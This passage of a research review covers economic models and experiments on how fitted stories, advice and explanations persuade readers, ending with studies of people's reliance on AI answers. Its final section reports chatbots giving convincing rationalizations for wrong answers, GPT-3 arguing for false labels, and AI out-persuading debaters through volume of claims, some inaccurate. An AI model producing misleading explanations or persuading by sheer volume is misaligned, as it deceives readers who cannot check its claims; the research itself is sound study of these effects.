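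The last buyer already has all the seller's evidence, so her story adds no information and he would make the same forecast without it. Similarly, an explanation computed from known features added no information for Guo and colleagues' ideal agent. Readers who can't interpret the data themselves may still benefit from an explanation. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of a patient who would ignore a test result unless a doctor explained it. Even a slanted explanation might leave such a patient better informed than no explanation would.

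New data test a fitted story better than the data it was fitted to. For his bestseller *Good to Great*, the business writer Jim Collins picked 11 companies whose shares had beaten the market for 15 years after a turning point, then looked for what they had in common. Schwartzstein and Sunderam compared two models of the companies' returns over 30 years, one with a constant average and one in which the average changed at the turning point. The returns were eight times as likely under the model with the change. In the nearly 20 years after the book came out, the same companies did slightly worse than the market. With those years included, the returns were 25 per cent less likely under the model with the change than under the constant one.

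Asking writers to commit to an interpretation before the data arrive may not be enough if they can offer several. Aina studies a persuader who supplies interpretations in advance without knowing what the reader will observe. The persuader can prepare a different one for each possible result, and the reader later adopts whichever fits. A story's fit with the data would be a real test only if the writer had committed to that story alone.

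### How far a story can move a reader

A person who judges stories by how well they fit the data will still reject some of them. Suppose an investor thinks that 20 per cent of funds are good, and that a good fund has high returns in 75 per cent of years and a bad one in 25 per cent. High returns then have a probability of 35 per cent, and seeing them raises his belief that the fund is good to 43 per cent. He will invest if that belief reaches 50 per cent. If a broker claims that only good funds have high returns, the probability of high returns falls to at most 20 per cent, so he rejects her story because it fits the returns worse than his original assumptions do.

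She does better by admitting that bad funds sometimes have high returns too. If good funds always have them and bad funds have them 18.75 per cent of the time, her story fits exactly as well as his default and raises his belief to 57 per cent. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that no acceptable story can do better, because

belief in a state after the story ≤ prior belief in that state / P(data | default model)

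Here the limit is 0.20/0.35. If the reader had thought only 10 per cent of funds were good, no story could have persuaded him to invest.

The limit on persuasion is looser when the data are improbable under the reader's default explanation, which is why random-looking results, such as share prices, leave so much room for persuasion. Longer records can also help the persuader. In simulations of the "this time is different" story, more data gave her more favourable stretches to choose from. By contrast, data that the reader will interpret in only one way eventually rule out false stories.

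Competition between writers does not reliably bring readers closer to the truth. If one writer wants a high forecast for the entrepreneur, the other wants a low one, and the reader will consider any model, then in the only equilibrium the reader stays at his prior of 50 per cent. Either writer can defeat a rival's story with one that makes the record look inevitable, and a reader who accepts that story learns nothing from the record, even though he has seen all of it.

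In this model, a persuader can raise the forecast for the entrepreneur to 99 per cent if the adviser sticks to the true explanation and the reader will consider any explanation. An adviser who is willing to use a false explanation to lead the reader to the correct forecast can limit the persuader to 76 per cent. Her explanation leads to the same forecast as the true one but fits the record 29 times better. An unfaithful rationale may therefore leave a reader with more accurate beliefs than the truth would.

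### Causal diagrams and false hope

Stories can also be attractive because they lead people to expect a good outcome. *A Model of Competing Narratives* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2020) represents a political narrative as a causal diagram, with arrows running from an action through other variables to an outcome. In the model, people forecast the outcome by multiplying the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes, using the true long-run correlations. They favour the combination of narrative and policy for which they forecast the best outcome.

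People who assume the wrong causal diagram can overestimate a benefit even when the correlations they rely on are accurate. *Choosing between Causal Interpretations* (Ambuehl and Thysen, 2024) gives the example of parents deciding whether to pay for a prestigious university. Suppose that half of all students are very able, and that 80 per cent of them attend prestigious universities, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Able students succeed in their careers 70 per cent of the time and the others 30 per cent, wherever they study. Graduates of prestigious universities then succeed 62 per cent of the time and other graduates 38 per cent. If parents draw an arrow from prestige to success, paying the extra fees seems to raise their child's chance of success by 24 percentage points. The correct diagram has arrows from ability to both prestige and success but none from prestige to success,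 so paying the fees has no effect on that chance. Parents could discover this by comparing students of equal ability, who succeed at the same rate at both kinds of university.

False narratives can survive alongside true ones because following the true one may make the false one look better. Ambuehl and Thysen illustrate this with masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Suppose illness costs society 2 in a season with masks and 10 in a season without them, and wearing masks costs 1. Under the true narrative, the total cost is 3 if people wear masks. Under the false narrative, masks have no effect, so illness will cost its long-run average whatever people do. If people wear masks in a share x of seasons, that average is 10 − 8x.

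When nobody wears masks, the expected loss under the false narrative is 10, and the true narrative is more attractive. If everyone wears them, the expected loss under the false narrative falls to 2, without the nuisance of masks, and people gradually adopt it. The two narratives are equally attractive when 10 − 8x = 3, where x is the share of seasons in which people wear masks, which gives x = 7/8. Society then follows the true narrative in seven seasons out of eight and the false one in the other. Comparing seasons with and without masks would show that the false narrative is wrong, but its followers don't make the comparison because its diagram has no arrow from masks to illness.

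### Learning with a wrong model

Experience should eventually correct such mistakes if people consider the truth possible, but more data may not help if their models rule it out. Bohren and Hauser (2021) identified the conditions under which people who learn with a wrong model settle on a false belief, keep cycling between beliefs, or end up in lasting disagreement.

A reader who mistakes selected evidence for complete evidence can become nearly certain of something false. Suppose ten writers each have ten separate items of evidence and show him the best two, as in the earlier example of selective reporting. Each favourable pair multiplies a naive reader's odds by 2.25, so ten pairs take him from even odds to more than 3,000 to 1. Even if the claim is false, all ten writers will have two favourable items to show about 60 per cent of the time.

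Disagreement can grow when two people trust the same source differently. A broadcaster might report good news about a policy 60 per cent of the time, whether or not the policy works. If one viewer thinks its reports are right 70 per cent of the time and another thinks they are wrong 70 per cent of the time, then as the reports accumulate, the first becomes certain that the policy works and the second that it doesn't.

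Beliefs can also cycle if acting on them produces evidence against them. In the mask example, suppose people consider only two theories. Under the first, the disease is serious and causes 10 units of harm without masks and 6 with them. Under the second, it is mild and causes 4 either way. People who believe the serious theory wear masks and observe 2 units of harm, which is closer to the mild theory's prediction. After enough such seasons, they conclude that the disease is mild, stop wearing masks, observe 10 units of harm and return to the serious theory. The cycle continues because both theories underestimate how well masks work.

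### Advisers who fit stories to a company's record

In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) tested whether people choose stories by their fit. Investors and advisers saw ten years of successes and failures at an imaginary company that had changed its chief executive once. Investors earned more for accurately estimating the chance of success under the current executive. Some advisers earned more if the investor's estimate was high, some if it was low and some if it was accurate, and the investor did not know which kind of adviser he had. The adviser sent the investor a date for the change and a success rate for each executive. In one version of the experiment the adviser knew the true values, and in another she had only the public record, and the investor knew this. Each version had 180 investors and 180 advisers.

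Advisers adjusted the whole story to support their claim. Those who wanted high estimates exaggerated the current executive's success rate and understated the previous one's, and those who wanted low estimates did the reverse. In one illustration, moving the change of executive from year six to year three lets an adviser claim that the current executive's success rate is 72 per cent when the true rate is 50.

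Investors' estimates moved towards what their advisers wanted, even when the advisers had no extra information. A strategically sophisticated investor would have ignored messages from such advisers. He would also have ignored the date and the previous executive's rate in any message, because in theory only the claim about the current executive matters.

To isolate the effect of fit, Barron and Fries added a computer adviser that always gave the true current success rate, and had investors choose between its message and a human's. In some rounds the computer chose the date and the previous executive's rate to fit the record well, and in others it chose them at random. Investors picked the human's message 7.8 percentage points less often when the computer's explanation fitted well. The computer's claim about the current rate was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the explanation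 alone. Here a fitted explanation drew people towards a true claim, much as an honest adviser would hope under Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory.

In another round, the computer sent the complete truth, including the real date and success rates. Investors still chose the human's story 49 per cent of the time. Some of the human advisers were paid for accuracy, and all of them had seen the computer's message before writing their own, so not all of these choices resulted from deception. But investors were evidently poor at recognizing the true explanation.

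Barron and Fries also tested three ways to protect investors. One told investors what their adviser stood to gain, and another had them write down their own interpretation before hearing the adviser's. None brought the average investor's estimate closer to the truth. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory suggests one reason warnings may fail. Someone who demands a much better fit from biased advisers responds less to all data, including data those advisers interpret correctly.

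### How people choose and invent causal stories

People look for more than fit with the data when they choose a causal explanation. Ambuehl and Thysen had participants choose between two or three causal diagrams. Each diagram came with a recommended action and the payoff to expect if the diagram was right. Taking more of the action cost more. Participants could consult correlations that were enough to rule out the wrong diagrams. The researchers estimated how many people used each method of choosing, first among university students and then, with a simpler version of the experiment, in the US general population.

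| How people chose | Students | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently found the correct diagram | nearly 40% | 5% |
| Used simple correlations, but not those that hold another variable fixed | 15% | 20% |
| Made no effective use of correlations | 45% | 75% |
| Favoured the diagram with the highest promised payoff | 15% | over 40% |
| Favoured the diagram that recommended the least action | 30% | 40% |

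The last two rows overlap with the others. They give some support to Eliaz and Spiegler's assumption about hope, although fewer than half of either group chose this way. The parents in the university example would need to make the kind of comparison that most people did not make. When members of the public were led to look at the data charts 13 percentage points more often, the share who found the correct diagram did not increase. Among students, 23 per cent preferred complex diagrams and 10 per cent preferred simple ones, so a more elaborate rationale may persuade some readers for reasons unrelated to how well it fits the data.

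People also invent wrong stories when they have no reason to deceive. Charles and Kendall (2025) asked participants to study a dataset and write advice for later participants. Many mistook correlation for causation, which led them and the people they advised into systematic errors. Disclosing conflicts of interest could not have prevented these errors.

Andre, Haaland and colleagues (2026) asked more than 10,000 US households and 100 academic experts to explain a surge in inflation, and converted their answers into causal diagrams. The households' diagrams were coarser than the experts' and differed widely from one another. Households focused more on supply than on demand, and often gave politically charged explanations. In further experiments, households' explanations affected how they interpreted new information and what inflation they expected.

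Such differences make it harder to persuade everyone with one public explanation. Schwartzstein and Sunderam compare the investor who thinks 20 per cent of funds are good with a second investor, who thinks 40 per cent are good and regards high returns as common and uninformative. A broker can persuade each of them separately. But any story that fits well enough for the second investor must imply that high returns are common, and the most favourable such story leaves the first investor 38 per cent confident in the fund, down from 43.

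## Experiments comparing observed choices with advice and explanations

In most experiments on selected evidence and fitted stories, some writers earned more by misleading their readers. To learn how useful reasons are when nobody has a motive to deceive, researchers compare people who see only another person's choice with people who also receive that person's advice or explanation.

### Advice without reasons

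Çelen, Kariv and Schotter (2010), in *An Experimental Test of Advice and Social Learning*, studied advice that contained no reasons. In each round, a computer drew eight random numbers between −10 and 10, one for each of eight subjects. Action A was correct if the numbers added up to zero or more; otherwise, B was correct. Subjects moved one after another, and each learned something only about the person just before her. Each subject chose a cutoff before seeing her own number. The computer then showed her the number and recorded A if it was above the cutoff and B if it was below.

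In one version of the game, subjects saw the previous person's action before choosing a cutoff. In a second they saw that person's advice, which was just the letter A or B, and in a third they saw both. A correct action earned 2 dollars. In the versions with advice, subjects earned another dollar if the next person acted correctly, so they had good reason to give sincere advice.

Suppose the first person's action is A. Her number was probably positive, and positive numbers average 5, so the second person should choose A unless his own number is below −5. His ideal cutoff is therefore −5, or +5 if he sees a B. If c is the size of one person's ideal cutoff, the size of the next person's is

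5 + c²/20

This gives 6.25 for the third person, rising to 8.2 for the eighth. The eighth person should go against the previous person's action because of their own number only about 9 per cent of the time.

In theory, subjects should treat advice exactly as they treat actions, because the best advice someone who has chosen the ideal cutoff can give is to recommend the action it produced. Advice could be worth less than an action, because there is also an equilibrium in which everyone gives random advice and everyone ignores it.

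The subjects, who had studied neither the theory nor each other's habits, followed advice far more often than they followed actions. A negative cutoff agrees with an A because it makes A the more likely action, and a positive cutoff agrees with a B.

| What subjects saw | Cutoff agreed | Cutoff disagreed | Cutoff was zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| The previous person's action | 44.2% | 39.2% | 16.6% |
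| The previous person's advice | 74.1% | 16.8% | 9.1% |
| Both, when they matched | 84.2% | 8.8% | 7.0% |
| Both, when they conflicted (agreement with the advice) | 60.2% | 24.1% | 15.7% |

More subjects agreed with the previous person after seeing advice than after seeing an action, but those who agreed chose cutoffs of about the same size in both cases.

Subjects also made better decisions with advice. They took the correct action, given the information available, 62.5 per cent of the time when they saw only actions, 72.0 per cent when they saw only advice and 76.8 per cent when they saw both. In theory, subjects should always choose a cutoff that agrees with the previous person, so those who saw actions made too little use of them. Advice partly corrected this mistake. A subject who already made ideal use of actions would have gained nothing from seeing advice instead.

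However, real advice may have contained more information than real actions, because subjects committed to a cutoff before seeing their numbers but gave advice afterward. If someone set an extreme cutoff of −8 and then drew −7, her recorded action would be A, but she might reconsider and advise B. About one in six pieces of advice contradicted the adviser's own action, most often when the cutoff was extreme and the number was close to it.

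To rule out this explanation, Çelen and colleagues ran another version in which subjects saw their own number and the previous person's action before acting, and gave no advice. When the number and the action favoured different choices, subjects copied the action 46.5 per cent of the time. The researchers compare this with the 74.1 per cent who agreed with advice, but subjects who agree with advice don't always follow it. A subject with a cutoff of −7 agrees with advice to choose A, yet she will still choose B if her number is below −7. If agreeing subjects set cutoffs of around 7, close to the theoretical average, they followed conflicting advice only about half the time, which is not much more than 46.5 per cent.

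The accuracy figures are better evidence. Subjects in the extra version acted correctly 63.2 per cent of the time, almost the same as in the original action-only game and 9 percentage points less than with advice. Çelen and colleagues suggest that giving advice makes people think the problem through again, and that recipients trust advice more because they know this. They did not test this, and they describe the result as a puzzle for theorists.

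### Hearing the speaker's reasons

In *Explanations*, Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2024) measured what a spoken reason adds to an answer. They asked 466 people in the United States 15 questions about finance. One asked whether actively managed funds earn more after fees than passive ones, and another asked what happens to the buying power of savings that earn 2.5 per cent when inflation is 3 per cent. Each question had a correct answer, or one on which financial economists broadly agree. Participants recorded an explanation for every question, producing 6,910 usable recordings with a median length of 26 seconds.

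In a second experiment, 1,103 listeners answered the same questions, learned what a randomly chosen speaker had answered, and could then change their own answer. In about 80% of cases, they also heard the speaker's explanation. Speakers had a chance of winning $10 if a listener matched with them ended up with the right answer, and the listeners knew this. A speaker who doubted her answer therefore gained nothing by sounding sure of it.

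The researchers ran two more experiments with new listeners. In one, listeners saw the speaker's answer and how certain she was of it, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the other, they read a transcript of the explanation, including every "um". The last two columns of the table cover conflicts, in which only the speaker or only the listener had the right answer.

| What listeners received | Gain in accuracy | Adopted the speaker's answer when it was right | Adopted it when it was wrong |
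|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 4.1 points | 42.8% | 23.1% |
| Answer and stated certainty | 5.1 points | 43.4% | 22.4% |
| Answer and transcript | 6.1 points | 50.9% | 22.0% |
| Answer and recording | 7.5 points | 55.8% | 22.9% |

Listeners who learned only the answer improved from 55.4 to 59.5 per cent correct, and those who also heard the explanation improved from 55.2 to 62.7. Hearing the recorded explanation made people 13 points more likely to adopt a right answer and hardly changed how often they adopted a wrong one. By the net test described earlier, this adds nearly 7 points to accuracy in conflicts, which made up about 40 per cent of all cases. If the explanations had merely made people more compliant, people would have adopted more wrong answers too.

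The same asymmetry appeared in 14 of the 15 questions. It was largest, at 26 points, for a question about compound interest. A listener who hears that interest also earns interest can check that reasoning. The exception was a question about how volatility affects the value of a call option (the right to buy a share at a fixed price). Many listeners probably knew too little about options to judge an explanation.

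Stated certainty made no significant difference, unlike the honest "clear" and "borderline" notes in the earlier example. Either the speakers' certainty was a poor guide to their accuracy, or listeners failed to use it. We can't tell which from the adoption rates. Only about one in seven recordings mentioned the speaker's confidence, so the recordings must have conveyed something besides certainty.

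Transcripts produced about 60 per cent of the benefit of recordings, so some of the benefit came from the speaker's voice. A voice can also reveal things about the speaker that are irrelevant to the question. Listeners adopted the answers of men and more educated speakers more often, and those of Black speakers less often, although nobody had told them who was speaking. These differences explained almost none of the gap between right and wrong answers. The transcript result is more relevant to someone reading a note in a file, though people may explain themselves differently when they write.

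### Sound, fallacious and irrelevant arguments

To find out why explanations did not help listeners reject wrong answers, Graeber and colleagues had research assistants identify every argument in the recordings, using a list drafted by GPT-4, and then sorted each explanation by the best argument it contained. A sound argument has true premises that support the conclusion. A fallacious argument is relevant but has a false premise or a conclusion that does not follow. Their appendix, Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2025), *Annotation Scheme and Survey Instructions for “Explanations”*, gives an example of an irrelevant argument from a speaker who preferred active funds because "actively sounds better than passively".

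The table shows how common each category was in conflicts, and how much the explanations changed adoption compared with hearing only the answer.

| Best argument in the explanation | Share when the speaker was right | Share when the speaker was wrong | Change in adoption of right answers | Change in adoption of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 55.8% | 4.7% | +18.8 points | about +4 points |
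| Fallacious | 10.5% | 51.0% | +12.1 points | +4.6 points |
| Irrelevant | 17.7% | 22.6% | +4.5 points | −10.1 points |
| None | 16.0% | 21.8% | +3.5 points | −2.3 points |

The steady 23 per cent for wrong answers combines two opposite effects. Fallacious arguments persuaded some listeners to abandon a right answer, while irrelevant ones helped others by putting them off a wrong answer they might have adopted. Graeber and colleagues contrast their results with a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and others, in which people were more likely to grant a request that came with a reason, whether the reason was good or bad. People in the finance experiment did distinguish between reasons, but not well enough to resist the fallacious ones.

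The argument that active fund managers can react quickly to the market appeared in 57.2 per cent of explanations for the wrong answer and only 2.9 per cent of explanations for the right one. By Bayes' rule, a listener who hears it should cut the odds that the speaker is right by a factor of about 20. Yet it was associated with a 32-point increase in the share of listeners who gave up the right answer for the wrong one. The argument that active funds charge higher fees, which mostly accompanied the right answer, was associated with a 21-point increase in switches to that answer.

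Listeners could have learned more from the explanations than they did. A listener who changed her answer only when she heard a sound argument would have adopted 56 per cent of the right answers and 5 per cent of the wrong ones, and would have been right in 75 per cent of conflicts. Actual listeners who heard the recordings also adopted 56 per cent of the right answers, but they adopted 23 per cent of the wrong ones and were right in 66 per cent of conflicts. Those who learned only the answer were right in 59 per cent.

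This comparison is somewhat unfair to the listeners, because an argument counts as sound only if its premises are true, and a person who can tell whether they are may already know the answer. The categories are also open to dispute. The appendix classifies as fallacious the argument that spreading money across different assets limits losses because the assets respond differently to market changes. That is close to the textbook reason for diversifying. If other good arguments were put in the same category, the 12-point effect of fallacious arguments for right answers may be partly due to listeners recognizing good arguments.

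### Richer explanations

Differences in argument quality accounted for at most a quarter of the gap between the effects on right and wrong answers, while the richness of the explanation accounted for about 60 per cent. GPT-4 scored each transcript for richness from 0 to 10, giving high scores to explanations that were detailed, comprehensive, nuanced, logically structured and fitted to the question. Explanations for right answers scored 0.76 standard deviations higher on average than those for wrong answers. Richness was by far the best predictor of whether listeners would follow a speaker, with an increase of one standard deviation going with an 11.8-point increase in adoption.

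These scores may reflect correctness as well as style. GPT-4 could presumably answer many of these questions, and when asked to reward logical structure, it might have given higher scores to correct reasoning. The correlation also doesn't show that richness itself persuaded anyone. Graeber and colleagues tested this in a 2026 revision of the paper, with an experiment that varied how richly an explanation was worded. Richer wording increased adoption even when independent human judges considered the arguments identical. The revised paper also reports that listeners imitate richer explanations more whether or not the answer is correct.

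In the original experiment, listeners did reasonably well by trusting detailed explanations, because speakers who knew the answer usually had more to say. But detail is a sign of a right answer only when it is harder to produce for wrong answers than for right ones. Language models can write a detailed explanation for almost any answer, so results from spontaneous human speech may not apply to them.

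The researchers now describe the overall benefit more cautiously. The abstract of the 2024 version states that explanations "strongly" improve accuracy, while the abstract of the February 2026 version (Graeber, Roth and Schesch, 2026) uses "somewhat". The later abstract still reports that explanations help right answers spread without stopping wrong ones, and that differences in content account for 60 per cent of this asymmetry. "Somewhat" seems to fit the 2024 figures better. Hearing an explanation improved accuracy by 82 per cent more than hearing the answer alone, but the difference was 3.4 percentage points.

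### When people have other motives

The benefits in both sets of experiments depended on speakers wanting their listeners to be right. Graeber and colleagues warn that when people want to persuade, the richness of an explanation may be a worse guide to the truth, or even a sign of falsehood. They note that political conspiracy theories are often very rich. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy, in which viewers failed to detect the lies in videos of people paid to invent a news story. Biased advisers also swayed the investors in Barron and Fries's experiment.

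Even sincere speakers may mislead others about things they want to be true. Psychologists and economists call a belief *motivated* if a person holds it partly because it is pleasant or convenient, such as a flattering view of one's own ability. According to Graeber and colleagues, a 2024 study by Grunewald and others examined whether such biases spread between people. It found that people's beliefs became more biased when they read each other's written opinions than when they could only observe what others did. In the finance experiment, by contrast, messages helped people more than observation did.

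The difference in subject matter could explain these opposite results. Few people have a personal stake in how inflation affects savings, so a listener who hears a good argument has little reason to resist it. When the writer and reader would both like the same thing to be true, a message can give the reader more reason to believe it than the writer's choice alone would. If so, two doctors who both hope that an expensive new treatment works could make each other more confident by exchanging reasons, even if both are honest.

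A misleading explanation may also be harder to disregard than a misleading number. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) used online experiments to study how false information can keep influencing beliefs after it is retracted or corrected. False numbers left little or no effect on participants' beliefs, but false stories left a substantial one. A doctor who learns that the test result in a colleague's note belonged to another patient can disregard the result, but the colleague's explanation of the illness may still influence her.

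In one experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants undervalued explanations that complemented their own information and made their decisions more accurate. If readers could choose whether to see the reasons for a decision, some would turn down reasons that would have helped them.

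## Explanations and people's reliance on AI answers

Chatbots usually explain their answers, and many readers know too little about the subject to judge either the answer or the explanation. *Overreliance* means adopting an AI system's wrong answers, and *underreliance* means rejecting its right ones. An explanation can reduce one of these errors while increasing the other. In Graeber and colleagues' experiment, explanations from human speakers reduced underreliance and left overreliance unchanged, but early results with AI systems were less favourable.

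In 2021 Gagan Bansal and others reported that explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect recommendations from an AI system. Chenglei Si and others found a similar pattern in 2023 among people who used a language model to check facts. The model's convincing explanations of wrong answers misled them.

### Explanations and links to sources

Si's experiment had only 16 people in each condition. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger one with 308 adults in the United States. Each person answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right. For each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional AI system called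 Theta. They weren't told that half of its answers were wrong. The answer came alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links to sources, or with both.

The researchers produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, once for the right answer to each question and once for the wrong one. All the explanations were therefore post-hoc rationalizations, although they resembled what ChatGPT wrote when it simply answered the question.

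The last column of the table assumes that people would adopt right and wrong answers at the same rates if Theta were more reliable.

| What came with the answer | Rejected right answers (underreliance) | Adopted wrong answers (overreliance) | Accuracy with half of Theta's answers right | Accuracy with 90% of them right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.8% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 21.8% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
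| Sources | 26.6% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 20.1% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

When answers came without sources, an explanation made people 11 percentage points more likely to adopt a right answer and 4.6 points more likely to adopt a wrong one. By the net test described earlier, this improves accuracy if Theta is right more than about 30 per cent of the time. On Kim and colleagues' own figures, the explanations did slightly more good than harm, although the researchers stress the rise in overreliance.

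This doesn't mean the explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers report no significant difference between the two increases, and adoption of wrong answers had less room to rise because it was already at 78 per cent. Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each response justified its answer. The average for explanations without sources was 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

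Only the sources reduced both underreliance on correct answers and overreliance on incorrect ones. Adding an explanation to the sources reduced underreliance by 6.5 points but raised overreliance by 8.7, so on these figures it reduces total errors only if the system is right more than about 57 per cent of the time. Most real chatbots would be right more often than that on ordinary questions. The sources were real and mostly accurate, and invented or irrelevant ones might only have made the answers look more trustworthy.

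Some readers also mistake explanations for accounts of the AI's actual reasoning. In a preliminary study, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine of them believed its responses described at least somewhat faithfully how it had reached its answers, while three who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected the idea.

### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

The probability a language model assigns to its answer is some evidence of whether that answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of this evidence reaches the reader. In the first experiment, 122 people read questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

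The researchers then took pairs of one right and one wrong answer and calculated how often the right one had received the higher estimate. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The models' own probabilities ranked the right answer higher in 75 to 78 per cent of pairs, but the readers' estimates did so in only 59 to 60 per cent. Most of the information in the models' probabilities about which answers were right was either absent from the explanations or not noticed by readers.

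In a second experiment, with 179 people, each explanation opened with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer. The explanations were long, short or contained no reasons. Readers gave higher estimates when the model was described as sure and when the explanation was longer. But longer explanations did not help them pick out the right answers. They ranked the right answer higher in 54 per cent of pairs with long explanations and in 57 per cent with no reasons, a difference that could easily be chance. The stated confidence was unrelated to the model's real confidence in this experiment, which would have misled readers whatever the explanation's length.

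When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the stated confidence happened to match the model's real confidence, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they were no more accurate when choosing an answer themselves, because most of them knew too little about the subject to make use of a warning that the model was unsure. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose another, they were right in 33 per cent of cases, and the model's answer would have been right in 39 per cent. These totals imply that they rejected about 14 per cent of the model's right answers and adopted about 78 per cent of its wrong ones. An accurate statement of uncertainty could still be valuable to someone who can look the answer up or ask an expert.

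### Explanations for false labels

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, studied what happens when an AI system argues for something false. They had 589 people rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), see feedback from an AI system and then revise their ratings. One group saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false". The other also saw a reason, which GPT-3 wrote by completing the sentence "This is true because" or "This is false because". About half the feedback was wrong, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024).

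The study measured how strongly people believed something, so it has no adoption rates. Instead, the effect of explanations on overreliance is measured by movement towards wrong labels, and their effect on underreliance by movement towards right ones. The table gives the average final ratings implied by the published regression.

| Headline | Label | Rating with label only | Rating with label and explanation |
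|---|---|---|---|
| True | "True" | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| False | "False" | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| True | "False" | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| False | "True" | 2.39 | 2.64 |

Explanations of right labels moved ratings towards the truth by 0.11 points on average, and explanations of wrong labels moved them away from it by 0.25. At those rates, explanations improve the average rating only if more than about 70 per cent of the labels are right. The labels had a much larger effect than the explanations. Calling a true headline false without explanation lowered its rating by a full point.

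Danry and colleagues also report that people changed their ratings 0.3 to 0.4 points more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones. This may be because someone who already leans towards the truth has further to move when the feedback is wrong, not because GPT-3's arguments for falsehoods were more persuasive.

The published paper's main results did not hold in a parallel experiment in which 610 people rated trivia. Explaining a wrong label had no significant extra effect in that experiment. At least one trivia item seems to be miscoded, though. The researchers treat "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange.

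Readers believed false headlines less when the explanation did not logically support the label, even if it sounded relevant. Scoring well on a test of reflective thinking gave no detectable protection against being misled.

### Persuasion by volume

A chatbot can also keep supplying reasons for as long as someone will talk to it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. The strongest humans were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policy positions they would argue for, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. In text conversations, the debaters moved people's agreement with a position by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about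 a neutral topic. The AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had since received coaching disappeared. These limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12.

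Policy positions have no agreed right answer, so overreliance and underreliance are undefined for them, but the claims made in their favour can be true or false. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. Thirteen averages are too few to establish what caused the difference. Still, listeners seem to have been poor at spotting falsehoods, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up".

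In another of the experiments, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and an AI system raised it by 21.3 pence. When people made a new decision about donating about four and a half months later, no effect was detectable. The effects on opinions also faded. After five to ten months, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

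### The cost of checking

The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes, too short a time to check 37 claims. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations often fail to reduce overreliance because of the effort that checking takes. People weigh the effort of working on a problem against what they stand to gain. They can accept the AI system's answer, solve the problem alone or check the answer, perhaps using the explanation. If the explanation is as hard to work through as the problem itself, they have no new reason to check. In the researchers' experiments, explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking easy.

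An explanation can make an answer easier to check and still lead to less checking. Suppose a reader thinks an answer is 90 per cent likely to be right and would spend up to ten minutes to avoid an error. If a check would always catch and correct an error, it is worth one minute of his time on average. He won't make a check that takes three minutes, but he will if an explanation cuts it to 30 seconds. But if the explanation also raises his confidence to 97 per cent, the check is worth only 18 seconds to him, so he skips it.

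Kim and colleagues' participants behaved much as this account predicts. They all received $3.75 whether or not they answered correctly. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and those who did spent about a minute longer on the question. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had sources but didn't open them. This difference may have arisen because careful people were more likely to open a source.

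The effort of checking cannot fully account for people's reliance on wrong answers, because they also missed errors that took seconds to find. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so a reader who noticed one had good reason to reject the answer. Yet people adopted wrong answers 70 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83 per cent when it was consistent. The contradictory and consistent explanations accompanied different questions, which may account for part of the gap.

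*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) goes further and argues that an explanation is useful only insofar as it lets a person verify the AI system's answer. Most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the method of explanation. This would explain why Graeber and colleagues' experiment had good results with compound interest and poor ones with call options. But "only" is too strong if an explanation can include an honest statement of confidence. Steyvers and colleagues' readers could not verify an answer by reading that the model was unsure of it, but the warning, when accurate, helped them judge the answer.

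### Averages over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI systems outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 standard deviations short of whichever was better alone, the people or the AI system. Both figures are adjusted for small samples.

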